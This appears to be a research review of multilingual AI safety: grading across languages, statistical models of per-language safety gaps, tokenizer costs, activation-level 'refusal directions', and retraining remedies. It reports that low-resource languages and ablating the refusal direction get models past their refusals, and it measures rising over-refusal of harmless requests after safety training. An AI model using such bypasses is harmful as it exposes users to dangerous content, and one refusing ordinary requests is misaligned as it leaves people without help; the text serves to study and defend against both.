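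Translating answers before grading them can change the grade. In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026), GPT-4o graded the same answers with and without translation. Its two verdicts matched for 95% of the answers in Haitian Creole and 83% in Swahili, but only 72% in Igbo. The share of Igbo answers it graded as harmful was 47% without translation and 57% with it. *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (2025) found that grading was more accurate without translation, but all the languages it tested, such as Spanish, Korean and Bengali, have much more text available than Igbo.

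### Do graders and native speakers agree?

Simple percentages of agreement can be misleading. If 95% of answers are safe, a grader that labels everything safe will agree with people 95% of the time. Researchers therefore often report Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. *IndicSafeEval* (2026) found kappas of 0.84 in Hindi and Bengali and 0.81 in Marathi when the choice was between safe and unsafe. *IndicSafe* (2026) found an average of only about 0.64 across 12 Indian languages, but its graders had four labels, which makes agreement harder.

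The evidence is thinner for less-resourced languages. In *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026), AI graders usually matched people on more than 85% of answers, but did notably worse and less consistently in Igbo. Zhang and colleagues report average kappas of 0.96 in English, 0.73 in Bengali, 0.74 in Javanese and a perfect 1.00 in Swahili. The Swahili figure deserves little weight because it comes from 30 answers, which the human evaluators read through Google Translate.

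Native speakers do not always agree either. *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic similar to kappa, and found 0.86 for English and 0.70 for Bengali. In the joint test, the Korean team's four reviewers often disagreed, and some changed their minds on a second reading. In one case, the English and French answers had much the same content, but only the French reviewer thought the answer was detailed enough to act on. Disagreements like this produce a gap between languages even when the model behaves the same way in both. Still, Vij and colleagues attributed more than 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages to real differences in the answers.

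### Harms missing from the English originals

*XL-SafetyBench* (2026) uses 25 categories of harm for each country, based on that country's institutions, online platforms and laws, to cover local harms that translated tests miss. Lemofouet and colleagues found that African languages have fewer safety tests of any kind than the languages of other multilingual regions, so guardrail weaknesses in African languages can go unmeasured.

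When prompts are written from scratch in each country, a model may fail more often on a Nigerian set than on an American one simply because the Nigerian requests were harder to recognise as harmful. Neuwinger and colleagues limited this problem by translating prompts and changing little except the local details.

*ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) varied the language and the setting separately. Each of its 670 security-related requests had four versions, in English and in Korean, about the United States and about Korea. Comparing only the English version about the United States with the Korean version about Korea could not have separated the two effects. The study tested 14 models and scored the harmful detail in their answers from 0 to 100. On a separate set of requests with no national setting, scores were about 10 points lower in Korean than in English. Scores were about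 4 points lower for a Korean setting than for an American one.

These models appeared safer in Korean, partly because of the prompts. Many prompts disguised the harmful request, and when Lee and colleagues removed the disguises, the advantage of Korean became small in closed models and reversed in open ones. The Korean answers were also half as long, and a checklist of harmful details tends to give longer answers higher harm scores, although a simple yes-or-no classification showed the same pattern. The AI graders' scores correlated least with people's scores on the literal Korean translations (0.75) and most on the prompts rewritten for Korea (0.95). Poor localisation can therefore make the grading worse as well as the prompts.

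### Separating the language from the prompt

A raw failure rate mixes all these causes together. Zhang and colleagues tried to separate them with item response theory, a statistical method that exam boards use to tell a weak student from a hard question. Here the models are the students, the prompts are the questions, and a safe answer counts as a correct one. The researchers ran the 315 MultiJail prompts in ten languages through 61 model configurations, ten times each, which gave 1.9 million answers. They modelled the probability of a safe answer as:

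P(safe) = σ(α × [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. If robustness and difficulty are equal, the number in square brackets is zero and the probability is 50%.

| Term | Depends on | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| θ (theta) | model | the model's overall safety robustness |
| δ (delta) | model and language | how much more or less robust that model is in that language |
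| β (beta) | prompt | how hard the prompt is to handle safely in English |
| γ (gamma) | language | the general difficulty of the language, for all models and prompts |
| τ (tau) | prompt and language | the extra gap for that prompt in that language |
| α (alpha) | prompt | how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones |

English is the baseline, so δ, γ and τ are all zero there.

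An invented example shows why the distinction matters. One model has θ = 2, four prompts each have β = 0 and α = 1, and δ is zero throughout. In English, each prompt has a failure rate of 1 − σ(2), or 12%. Language A is harder in general, with γ = 1 and no extra gaps. Language B is no harder than English except on the fourth prompt, where τ = 2.9.

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 | Average |
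|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 12% | 12% | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| Language A | 27% | 27% | 27% | 27% | 27% |
| Language B | 12% | 12% | 12% | 71% | 27% |

A league table would rank A and B as equally unsafe. But the developer needs to improve safety overall in A, while the first step in B is to have a native speaker check whether prompt 4 was mistranslated.

### Findings of the item response study

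The 61 configurations are 16 models, each tested at up to four settings of randomness. English was the least safe language in 22 configurations, including all 16 for xAI's Grok, all four for DeepSeek's model and two of the five for Anthropic's Claude. Counted by model, English was the least safe for six of the 16. OpenAI's GPT models followed the more familiar pattern and often did worst in Swahili or Javanese.

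Grok failed more often in English than in three low-resource languages, even after Zhang and colleagues excluded answers that showed it had not understood. Its failure rate was then 22% in English, 16% in Javanese, 15% in Swahili and 13% in Bengali. The excluded answers could have made Grok look safer in the low-resource languages, but they were only 2.2% of its answers there. This reversal, with more failures in English, also appeared in 22 of 53 configurations on a second set of prompts.

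Lee and colleagues got a compatible result when they ran MultiJail on 13 models from 2025 and 2026. The average unsafe response rate was 24.5% in low-resource languages and 22.2% in high-resource ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap was close to zero for most of the large models, but it was 17 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B and 9 for Mistral Large 3.

The extra gaps (τ) were most common in Javanese (44% of the prompts tested for them) and Swahili (34%), compared with 17% to 27% in the other languages. Zhang and colleagues report that the largest gaps cluster in physical crimes, especially theft, and suggest that models transfer such concepts between languages less well than abstract ones. The evidence for theft is weak, because the hot-wiring prompt accounts for seven of the 15 largest gaps, in seven languages, and its Bengali version is a known mistranslation. Without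 those seven entries, the average for theft among the 100 largest gaps drops from 4.0 to about 2.1, slightly below the average for discrimination.

Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ overall, so bad translations severely distort a few prompts but have little effect on most. Among 30 prompts with perfect translations but very large gaps, native speakers saw a possible cultural reason for the gap in 12. One of these was a request for a person's US Social Security number, which has no direct equivalent in some countries.

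### What the formula leaves out

The data cannot fully separate a language's general difficulty (γ) from its extra gaps on particular prompts (τ), because adding 1 to γ and subtracting 1 from every τ in that language leaves the predictions unchanged. To separate them, Zhang and colleagues picked 40 "anchor" prompts that seemed to behave alike in all languages and assumed that τ was close to zero for them. In simulated data where half the prompts had gaps in the same direction, 60% of the chosen anchors had gaps, which is worse than choosing at random. When the gaps ran in a mix of directions like that in the real data, 27% of the anchors had gaps. Which gaps rank as largest also depends on the baseline language. When another language replaced English, only a little over half of the 100 largest gaps stayed in the top 100, on average, although English remained the least safe language for 19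 to 22 configurations.

Treating τ as a measure of the model is also an assumption, because τ is whatever the other terms fail to explain, which can include a mistranslation, a cultural difference or a grading error. A grader that was too strict on all Javanese answers would raise γ and make the language itself look harder. If translation made every prompt sound milder, other languages would look safer than English. Milder translations could not fully explain the English reversal, because Grok and GPT received the same prompts and showed opposite patterns.

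The method also treats invalid answers as if they were missing at random. Invalid answers made up 0.7% of the data, so the assumption did little harm here, but it would be a serious problem for the Llama model whose answers in Swahili were 30% invalid. The study tested only closed models, most of them small or fast versions.

Finally, using a single θ assumes that safety is one trait. The MultiJail data supported this fairly well, since models that refused one kind of harm tended to refuse others, but the second set barely supported it. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues found three factors, including refusal strictness and truthfulness, across eight safety tests and 192 models. Those tests cover much more than refusals, so one number may be adequate for measuring refusal of harmful requests but not safety in general.

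### What to demand of a reported gap

At a minimum, a report should give the unsafe response rate in each language and, separately, the share of garbled or irrelevant answers, so that readers can decide how to count those answers. It should include harmless requests in the same languages, to show whether the model's safeguards fail in a language or the model just handles that language poorly. Native speakers should have checked the prompts, especially the few with the largest gaps. They should also have graded a sample of answers in every language without seeing the AI grader's grades. The report should give their agreement with the AI grader for each language, since a good average can hide poor agreement in one language, such as Igbo.

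The gap should also remain when the grader changes. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), the follow-up to the joint test, used two graders for this reason. When Zhang and colleagues replaced GPT-5.2 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the grader, the failure rate of GPT-4o mini rose from 6.6% to 9.7%. A gap of two or three points between languages, measured with one grader, is therefore weak evidence that speakers of one language are less protected.

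## Why does safety training in one language not carry over to another?

Developers mostly use English examples to teach models to refuse harmful requests. This training protects Hausa or Khmer speakers only if the model handles a harmful request in their language much as it handles the same request in English. It may not, because it learned from little text in the language, because its tokenizer breaks the language into fragments, or because its safety training included hardly any examples in it. Researchers who have examined the internals of open models disagree about where in the model refusal fails.

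### Unequal shares of training text

Developers rarely publish the mix of languages in a model's training data, so researchers often use Common Crawl's web archive as a stand-in. In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto sorted 23 languages by their share of that archive. Ten languages, including English, Polish and Dutch, each have more than 1%. Seven, including Hindi, Korean and Thai, each have between 0.1% and 1%. The other six, Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba, each have less than 0.1%. The three small open models tested refused 88% of harmful requests in the top group, 79% in the middle group and 44% in the bottom group, so most of the drop is between the middle and bottom groups.

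The amount of text in a language predicts refusals better than the number of speakers does. In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) tested Alibaba's Qwen2.5 14B on machine-translated harmful requests. The resource class in the table, from 0 to 5, reflects how much data exists for a language.

| Language | Native speakers (millions) | Resource class | Harmful requests not refused |
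|---|---|---|---|
| English | 380 | 5 | 5% |
| Belarusian | 5.1 | 3 | 25% |
| Yoruba | 47 | 2 | 62% |
| Bashkir | 1.1 | 1 | 88% |
| Tajik | 8.4 | 1 | 92% |

Belarusian probably also benefits from its closeness to Russian, with which it shares an alphabet and much of its vocabulary. Tajik speakers can largely understand Persian, which is also a large language, but they write in Cyrillic while Persian speakers use Arabic script. Aziz and colleagues found that the smaller Qwen2.5 7B refused 67% of harmful requests in Persian, so Tajik seems to benefit little from its closeness to Persian. The two studies used different graders and model sizes, so this is only a hint that sharing a script matters.

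### Tokenizers that break words into fragments

A model processes text as tokens rather than as letters or words. A tokenizer cuts the text into these tokens using a fixed vocabulary that the developer builds before training. The usual method starts from single bytes and repeatedly merges sequences that occur often in a sample of text. A common English word becomes one token, while a word in a rare script may stay split into fragments, some smaller than a letter.

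*The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam, 2026) counted the tokens in 2,009 sentences professionally translated into the languages of India, then divided each language's total by the total for the same sentences in English. A ratio of 2 means that a language needs twice as many tokens as English to express the same thing.

| Language | GPT-4 | GPT-4o and GPT-5 | Qwen2.5 | Sarvam-30B |
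|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 4.78 | 1.57 | 4.43 | 1.31 |
| Tamil | 7.63 | 1.98 | 6.11 | 1.47 |
| Odia | 12.48 | 5.01 | 9.73 | 1.43 |
| Santali | 12.76 | 13.72 | 8.93 | 1.81 |

OpenAI's newer tokenizer removed most of the penalty for Hindi and Tamil but made it slightly worse for Santali, which has its own script, Ol Chiki. The last column shows the tokenizer that Sarvam AI, an Indian company, built for these languages. Its low ratios show that the penalty comes mostly from the developer's choice of vocabulary and only slightly from the languages themselves.

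*The African Language Tax* (Somide, 2026) reports a median ratio of 1.88 for African languages with GPT-5's tokenizer, and a ratio of 7.4 for Amharic. Google's Gemma 4 had the best tokenizer of those tested, with an average of 2.38. Somide compared tokens per word rather than per sentence, which gives a higher ratio to languages that express in one word what English expresses in several. The figures for African and Indian languages are therefore not directly comparable.

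Extra tokens cost money because companies charge for model use by the token. Arimbur and colleagues estimate that a customer-service chatbot handling 100,000 conversations a month on GPT-4o would cost about 57,000 rupees in English and 284,000 in Odia. A developer who ran a guard model over every message would face a similar extra cost if the guard model's tokenizer split Odia into as many tokens.

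The effect of tokenization on safety is less certain. Qwen2.5's tokenizer splits Hindi into tokens that average about one character. Such fragments carry little meaning on their own, so the model has to reassemble words before it can recognise a harmful request. *The Token Tax* (2025) compared the accuracy of ten models in 16 African languages and found that each extra token per word was associated with a drop of up to 18.5 percentage points. But the relationship was statistically significant in only about half of the comparisons, and the study measured correct answers, not refusals. Languages with bad tokenization also tend to have little training text, which could produce the same pattern.

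Refusal rates suggest that tokenization is a secondary cause. Aziz and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 7B refused 66% of harmful requests in Hindi, even though Hindi needs 4.4 times as many tokens as English. It refused only 23% in Swahili, which avoids the worst splitting into tokens because it uses the Latin alphabet. The refusal rate was lowest, at 4%, in Amharic, which has little text available and a script that is split badly.

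### Safety examples written in English

Refusal training needs its own examples, typically sample refusals and preference data, in which people or other models have compared two answers and picked the better one. Training on this data makes the model more likely to give the preferred kind of answer. Lemofouet and colleagues name a shortage of preference data from native speakers as one of the main reasons for the language gap.

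Companies rarely publish the language mix of their safety training data, so outsiders can't tell how much of it is in English. Published safety datasets give some idea of the coverage. Two of the larger ones described by Lemofouet and colleagues contain 386,000 and 266,000 examples, but each covers only nine languages.

The number of languages a developer lists can overstate the variety of the training examples. The guard models PolyGuard and Qwen3Guard have reported coverage of 17 and 119 languages, but *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) notes that such multilingual data relies substantially on machine translation of English examples. Translated training examples omit the same local harms as translated tests.

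Refusal rates alone do not distinguish a model that was trained on too little text in a language to understand a request from one that, like GPT-4o mini in Yoruba, understood it and answered anyway. Researchers therefore examined models' internal activity.

### How to measure harmfulness inside a model

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a long list of numbers called an activation. Requests with related meanings tend to produce similar activations, so researchers can look for a pattern in the activations that distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones.

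The usual method is to collect activations from many requests of each kind, at one layer and at the end of the request, and to average them. The harmfulness direction is the difference between the two averages, scaled to a length of 1:

v = (average for harmful requests − average for harmless requests) / length of that difference

A new request gets a harmfulness score by projection onto this direction. The researcher multiplies each number in its activation by the matching number in v and adds up the products:

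score = h · v

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but this invented example uses two. Suppose harmful requests average (5, 3) and harmless ones average (1, 0). The difference is (4, 3), which has a length of 5, so v is (0.8, 0.6). A request with the activation (5, 2) scores 0.8 × 5 + 0.6 × 2 = 5.2, which is close to the average harmful score of 5.8 and far from the average harmless score of 0.8.

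The score affects whether the model refuses. Andy Arditi and colleagues showed in 2024 that subtracting such a direction from a model's activations stops it from refusing harmful requests in English, while adding the direction makes it refuse harmless ones. Many papers therefore call it the "refusal direction", although they calculate it from harmful and harmless requests.

### Overlapping scores and low scores

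Suppose a model refuses whenever the score exceeds 4. A real model has no such sharp cut-off, but it becomes more likely to refuse as the score rises. The table gives invented scores for three harmless and three harmful requests in each language.

| | Harmless requests | Harmful requests | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.5, 1.0, 1.5 | 5.0, 6.0, 7.0 | 3 of 3 |
| Language A | 1.0, 3.0, 5.0 | 2.0, 3.5, 5.5 | 1 of 3 |
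| Language B | −1.0, 0.0, 0.5 | 2.0, 2.5, 3.0 | 0 of 3 |

In language A, the harmful and harmless scores overlap. The model refuses one harmless request, and no other cut-off would solve the problem, so the model has to learn to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Catching all three harmful requests would take a cut-off below 2, and the model would then also refuse two of the three harmless ones.

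Language B is easier to repair, although it looks worse because the model refuses nothing. Every harmful request scores higher than every harmless one, and a cut-off of 1 would separate them perfectly. That cut-off should apply only to Language B, because in English it would block a harmless request that scores 1.5.

### Directions that work across languages

Early evidence suggested that languages largely share one harmfulness direction. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, translated harmful and harmless requests into 13 languages and calculated the direction from the English ones. Subtracting it weakened refusals in every language they tested. Directions from German, Chinese and Thai worked almost as well, and with them subtracted, models answered roughly 90% or more of harmful requests in the other languages. The directions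 from different languages were nearly parallel.

If the direction is shared, something else must explain the language gap. Wang and colleagues proposed that harmful and harmless requests are less well separated outside English, as in language A. They measured the separation with a silhouette score, which approaches 1 when two groups are compact and far apart. In Llama 3.1 8B, the score was 0.50 for English, 0.22 for German and 0.32 for Yoruba.

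Those numbers fit the explanation poorly. German has worse separation than Yoruba by silhouette score, yet Llama answered only 3.5% of the harmful requests in German and 83% of those in Yoruba. Wang and colleagues suggest that the Yoruba requests form compact groups that are still too close together, which would raise the score without helping the model. Either way, the score does not reliably predict which languages are unsafe.

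Yoruba was also the only clearly low-resource language in the study. Adding the English direction cut the share of harmful requests that Gemma 2 9B answered to zero in most languages, but only from 58% to 28% in Yoruba. The claim of universality therefore rested mainly on results from languages where safety training already worked.

Ivanova repeated the test on Qwen2.5 14B with Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. Adding the English direction cut the share of harmful requests answered from 25% to 1% in Belarusian, but only from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik. When Ivanova subtracted the Bashkir direction from the model's activations in English, the share answered rose only from 5% to 6%. Subtracting the Tajik direction raised it to 33%, and subtracting the Belarusian direction raised it to 93%. A direction taken from a language in which the model rarely refuses therefore works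 poorly in other languages, even though the English direction still has some effect in that language.

### Evidence for a missing connection to English

Oppong and colleagues argue that African languages hardly connect to the English safety pattern at all. They compared harmful and harmless texts in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili at layer 16 of Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. For each language they calculated the difference between the average activations, then measured how much of the English difference it contained:

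retained share = (English difference · other language's difference) / (English difference · English difference)

In the earlier example, the English difference was (4, 3). If the difference in another language is (3, −3.5), the retained share is (4 × 3 − 3 × 3.5) / (4 × 4 + 3 × 3) = 1.5 / 25, or 6%. The two groups of texts are nearly as far apart in that language as in English (4.6 instead of 5), but the direction of the difference is mostly unrelated to the English one.

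| Retained share, literal translations | Twi | Hausa | Amharic | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 3.7% | −0.6% | 2.1% | −7.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.8% | −1.6% | −7.4% | 27.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8.6% | 1.0% | −1.2% | −1.1% |

A negative share means that harmful texts scored lower on average than harmless ones on the English direction. Requests rewritten to fit local life had nearly the same direction as the literal versions in every pairing, so unfamiliar cultural content is unlikely to be the main cause.

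Oppong and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is correlational. They observed activations without changing them, so they could not test whether a stronger connection would have produced refusals. They also warn that splitting Amharic text into fragments probably distorts the activations before any safety mechanism operates.

### Recalibrating the signal without retraining

Aziz and colleagues reach a more hopeful conclusion, that the harm signal is usually present but fails to produce a refusal. They tested Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B on the same 572 harmful and 500 harmless requests in all 23 languages. They calculated one harmfulness direction from the ten best-resourced languages and used it to score requests in the others.

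A statistic called AUC measured how well the scores separated the two kinds of request. It is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. AUC exceeded 0.85 in most languages, including several in which the model rarely refused. Harmful requests scored lower in the low-resource languages, as in language B. Adding the direction restored many refusals, but these languages needed a larger amount of it than English or German.

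The researchers then built a fix that doesn't change the model's parameters. A simple classifier uses the activation to predict whether the request is harmful. If so, the method adds the harmfulness direction while the model writes its answer, and otherwise it removes the direction. One version set the classifier's cut-off with examples from the well-resourced languages only, and another added 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in the target language. The table gives averages over the six low-resource languages.

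| Model | Harmful refused, unaltered | Harmful refused, no local examples | Harmful refused, 64 local examples | Harmless refused, unaltered | Harmless refused, 64 local examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 29% | 55% | 63% | 14% | 20% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 70% | 84% | 91% | 10% | 11% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33% | 24% | 48% | 6% | 7% |

The gains are large, and over-refusal rose much less than correct refusals did. Sixty-four examples are far too few to teach a model what harm means in Khmer, so most of the information must already have been in the activations. Llama became less safe when the cut-off was set using other languages, which fits the idea that the scores had shifted and needed correcting for each language.

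The experiment is weaker evidence about how the model itself works. A strong enough push towards refusal can make a model refuse almost anything, so the restored refusals alone prove little. The important result is that the refusals were selective, but this depends on a classifier that the researchers trained and attached. The classifier shows that the activations contain information about harm, but the unaltered model may be unable to use it.

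The remaining failures also differed between models. In Gemma, the classifier had labelled a harmful request as harmless in 94% of them. In Qwen, it had correctly labelled the request as harmful in 68% of them, but the model still did not refuse after the push. Many of these cases were in Amharic. The grader counted garbled answers as failures to refuse, and native speakers in the study by Oppong and colleagues saw the same Qwen model garble Amharic script, so Qwen may sometimes have been unable to write a refusal.

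### Do the two papers conflict?

The two papers agree on how the models behave. Oppong and colleagues also describe a model that understands a harmful request but still answers it, and both papers attribute this to a broken link between understanding and refusal.

Even the measurements are compatible up to a point, because the retained share depends on the distance between the average scores, while AUC depends only on how the individual scores are ordered. If harmful requests in some language scored between 0.4 and 0.5 and harmless ones between 0.1 and 0.2, the distance would be tiny compared with English, but the AUC would be a perfect 1.

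That does not explain the negative shares. The papers have two models, Llama and Qwen, and two languages, Amharic and Swahili, in common. Both found a positive signal for Swahili in Llama. Their results conflict for Swahili in Qwen and for Amharic in both models. In those three cases, Oppong and colleagues found that harmful texts scored slightly lower than harmless ones, while Aziz and colleagues found that they usually scored higher.

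The most likely reason is the choice of harmless texts. Oppong and colleagues used a different dataset of harmless texts for each language or pair of languages, and took the Twi texts from a collection of translated sentences. The harmful and harmless texts in Twi therefore differ in topic and style in ways that the English texts don't, which could hide a harm signal that the languages share. The choice of layer matters less, at least for Qwen, where one team used layer 16 and the other used layer 15.

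Aziz and colleagues avoided this problem by translating the same requests into every language, but their design may overstate how well a direction detects harm across languages. Their harmful and harmless requests also came from different English collections. If the collections differ in style, translation carries that difference into every language, and a direction that partly detects style will seem to detect harm in all of them.

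### Tests with matched requests

Pairing each harmful request with a closely matched harmless one reduces the problem of style. In *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, Kompella and Mahajan (2026) used 100 such pairs in English, Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam to study Sarvam-30B, a model that sends each token through a few of its many specialised subnetworks. In the middle layers, the directions separating harmful from harmless requests were nearly parallel between English and the Indian languages, with a cosine similarity of 0.90, where 1 means the same direction. The signal was weaker in the Indian languages, where the harmful and harmless averages were only about 60% to 67% as far apart as in English.

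The change in activations that accompanied a refusal was almost unrelated to the harmfulness direction and was largest in the final layers, where the languages also had less in common. Of the ten experts most closely associated with harm in English, each Indian language shared five to seven in the middle of the model but at most two in the last layer. Such a model can detect harm in much the same way in Hindi and English and still fail to refuse in Hindi.

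Kompella and Mahajan tested the link by adding the harmfulness direction at every step while the model wrote its answer. The model then refused 65% of the harmful requests it had previously answered, compared with 4% of harmless ones. A random change of the same size made it refuse only about 13% of the harmful requests. The result supports Aziz and colleagues, but the model was built for Indian languages and so had far more exposure to them than most models have to Twi or Khmer.

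Tests with matched requests give worse results for languages with less text. In three small open models, Ifebi and colleagues found a clear harm signal in languages such as Hindi and Swahili, but it was too weak to trigger refusal. In Yoruba and Zulu, they found almost no usable signal in the later layers. The good separation that Aziz and colleagues report for Yoruba may therefore be partly due to the style of the requests. It may also depend on which layer was measured. Ivanova found that, compared with the layer researchers would normally measure, the harm signal aligned best with English several layers later in Bashkir and several layers earlier in Tajik.

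Both faults probably exist, and the balance between them shifts as text becomes scarcer. In Hindi, a model mostly recognises harm but fails to act on it, so a few local examples may help a lot. In Yoruba or Zulu, a small model may not have learned to recognise harm reliably, and adjusting a cut-off cannot fix that.

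## What narrows the language gap, and what does it cost?

Developers can train a model to refuse harmful requests in more languages, or they can add a separate filter that checks requests and answers. Several of these remedies have reduced unsafe answers more than the recalibration in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* did. But some of them also made models refuse more harmless requests or do worse at other tasks.

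### Making training examples from templates

The most direct remedy is to train models to refuse harmful requests in many languages, but the training examples are hard to get. Hiring native speakers is expensive, and a well-trained language model often refuses to translate a harmful request. In October 2026, Neuwinger and colleagues published a method that avoids these refusals. It removes the harmful words from an English request, translates the harmless text that remains, and then adds harmful words in the new language.

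One of their examples is a request for a message urging students to bully a classmate. It goes through these steps:

1. Google's Gemma 4 31B replaces the harmful details with labelled slots, which leaves a template such as "Write a message encouraging GROUP to join in the ACTIVITY of a VICTIM".
2. A second model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, checks that the template makes sense and keeps the original intent.
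3. Gemma translates the text around the slots and writes two paraphrases, and GPT-OSS checks them.
4. Gemma fills the slots in the new language. Each of the three wordings gets five sets of details, for up to 15 harmful requests. A German one asks football fans to harass a referee.
5. Gemma also fills the slots with innocent details, which produces harmless requests with nearly the same wording.
6. Where possible, Gemma writes a local version with details from a "cultural card", a list of a language community's social groups, organisations, historical events, public figures and charged terms.
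7. GPT-OSS checks the finished requests. Gemma then writes refusals for the harmful ones and helpful answers for the harmless ones.

The local German version named a far-right movement and used "Passdeutsche" ("passport Germans"), a slur for naturalised citizens. The small open model Olmo 3 7B refused all five ordinary German versions but complied with the local one. After training on the new data, it refused the local version too.

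The method turned 2,000 English requests into about 1.5 million training prompts in 44 languages, including Amharic, Swahili and Yoruba. Local versions are a small part of these prompts because GPT-OSS found suitable local details for only 28% of the templates.

### What the training achieved

Neuwinger and colleagues trained several small open models in two stages. The models first learned to imitate the sample refusals and helpful answers, mixed with general training data to preserve their other skills. They then learned from pairs of better and worse answers, mostly their own. The table shows results before and after both stages. The first two measures are averages over up to 60 languages, and the third is the score on an English-language test of school mathematics.

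| Model | Unsafe answers | Harmless requests refused | Mathematics score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 10.3% → 1.4% | 10.3% → 6.3% | 63 → 51 |
| Apertus v1.5 8B | 2.3% → 1.3% | 23.2% → 6.0% | 80 → 72 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 21.5% → 2.9% | 2.7% → 19.8% | 83 → 76 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.9% → 2.0% | 4.5% → 5.3% | 84 → 69 |

Unsafe answers fell by more than 85% in three of the four models. A drop also appeared when graders from another model family checked a sample of answers from Apertus 8B and Llama, although their grades for individual answers often differed from the main grader's.

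Over-refusal fell in both Apertus models and rose slightly in Llama, but rose sevenfold in Olmo. Llama refused 14.1% of harmless requests after the first stage of training, nearly three times as many as after both stages. Many of these first-stage failures were hedged or partial answers rather than outright refusals. The second stage could correct them because it focused on harmless requests, which made up 91% of the answer pairs for Apertus.

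All four models scored 7 to 16 points lower in mathematics. Neuwinger and colleagues suspect that the general training data they mixed in caused part of the drop. If so, a better mixture would reduce it.

### Over-refusal by language

The averages hide large differences between languages. The table gives the share of harmless requests that three of the models refused before and after training.

| Language | Apertus 8B | Olmo 3 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
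|---|---|---|---|
| English | 21% → 6% | 10% → 10% | 6% → 6% |
| German | 14% → 4% | 5% → 15% | 5% → 3% |
| Hindi | 17% → 9% | 3% → 12% | 2% → 6% |
| Swahili | 7% → 11% | 0% → 45% | 6% → 6% |
| Yoruba | 0% → 27% | 1% → 10% | 0% → 15% |
| Welsh (not in the training data) | 3% → 10% | 5% → 7% | 3% → 13% |

Over-refusal did not noticeably increase in English in any of the three models. In Swahili, Olmo went from refusing almost no harmless requests to refusing nearly half of them. In Yoruba, over-refusal rose in all three models, even though Yoruba was one of the training languages.

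The true rates are probably lower, because some test requests were not clearly harmless. Some rates also rest on fewer than 30 answers. But neither problem easily explains why over-refusal rose in Yoruba while it stayed flat or fell in English. A more likely explanation is that a model that processes Yoruba poorly learns to refuse anything that resembles a harmful request, because it cannot distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

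Training can also make unsafe responses more common. Olmo's unsafe response rate in Amharic rose from 6% to 23%, possibly because it first wrote Amharic too badly to give harmful answers and then became more fluent through training.

### Do developers need examples in every language?

No developer can collect safety examples in thousands of languages, so a remedy is much more useful if it also works in languages missing from the training data. Neuwinger and colleagues tested 16 such languages. In those languages, Llama's unsafe response rate fell from 16.0% to 2.1%, almost exactly as much as in the languages it was trained on.

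Several of the 16 languages, such as Catalan, Galician and Bosnian, are close relatives of languages in the training data. Hausa and Zulu are a harder test. After training, Apertus 8B still gave unsafe answers to 7% of requests in Hausa and 10% in Zulu, compared with an average of 2% across all 16.

Training refusals only in English is cheaper, but it can make a model stop answering in the user's language. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers removed refusals from Llama models and then trained the models to refuse again. After training on English refusals alone, the 8-billion-parameter model's share of answers in the right language fell by nearly 40% in German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. The 70-billion-parameter model kept answering in the right language.

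### Teaching a model to refuse by meaning

*LASA* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tries to make refusals learned in a few languages work in every language. A model's early and late layers group requests mainly by language, while its middle layers group them mainly by meaning.

To find the best layer, the researchers calculated two silhouette scores for each one. S(meaning) is high when translations of the same request lie close together, and S(language) is high when requests in the same language do. They chose the layer where the difference was largest:

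chosen layer = the layer with the highest value of S(meaning) − S(language)

They then trained a small network to turn the activations at that layer into a single number for how harmful the request was. Finally, they trained the model to use that number when writing its answer. All the training examples were in English, Chinese and Korean.

Qwen2.5 7B's unsafe response rate on the Swahili MultiJail prompts fell from 56% to 13%. Six ordinary training methods that used the same three languages left it between 44% and 57%. In Bengali, the rate fell from 27% to 5%, while the ordinary methods left it between 11% and 19%. Average scores on tests of general ability rose slightly, but those tests cover subjects such as mathematics and general knowledge, so they do not measure whether the model started refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous.

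How well the method works depends on how well the model already understands the language. Among Qwen2.5 models of different sizes, those with better general knowledge in Swahili recognised harmful Swahili requests more accurately, although the gains levelled off. The method is therefore most promising for languages that a model understands but in which it was never trained to refuse harmful requests.

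Neuwinger's team and Yang's team both tested Llama 3.1 8B on Swahili versions of HarmBench requests. The template method cut unsafe answers from 17% to 3%, and the meaning-based method cut them from 58% to 16%. The final rates are not comparable because the starting rates for the same model were so different. The relative reductions were 85% and 72%, but only the template method had used Swahili examples.

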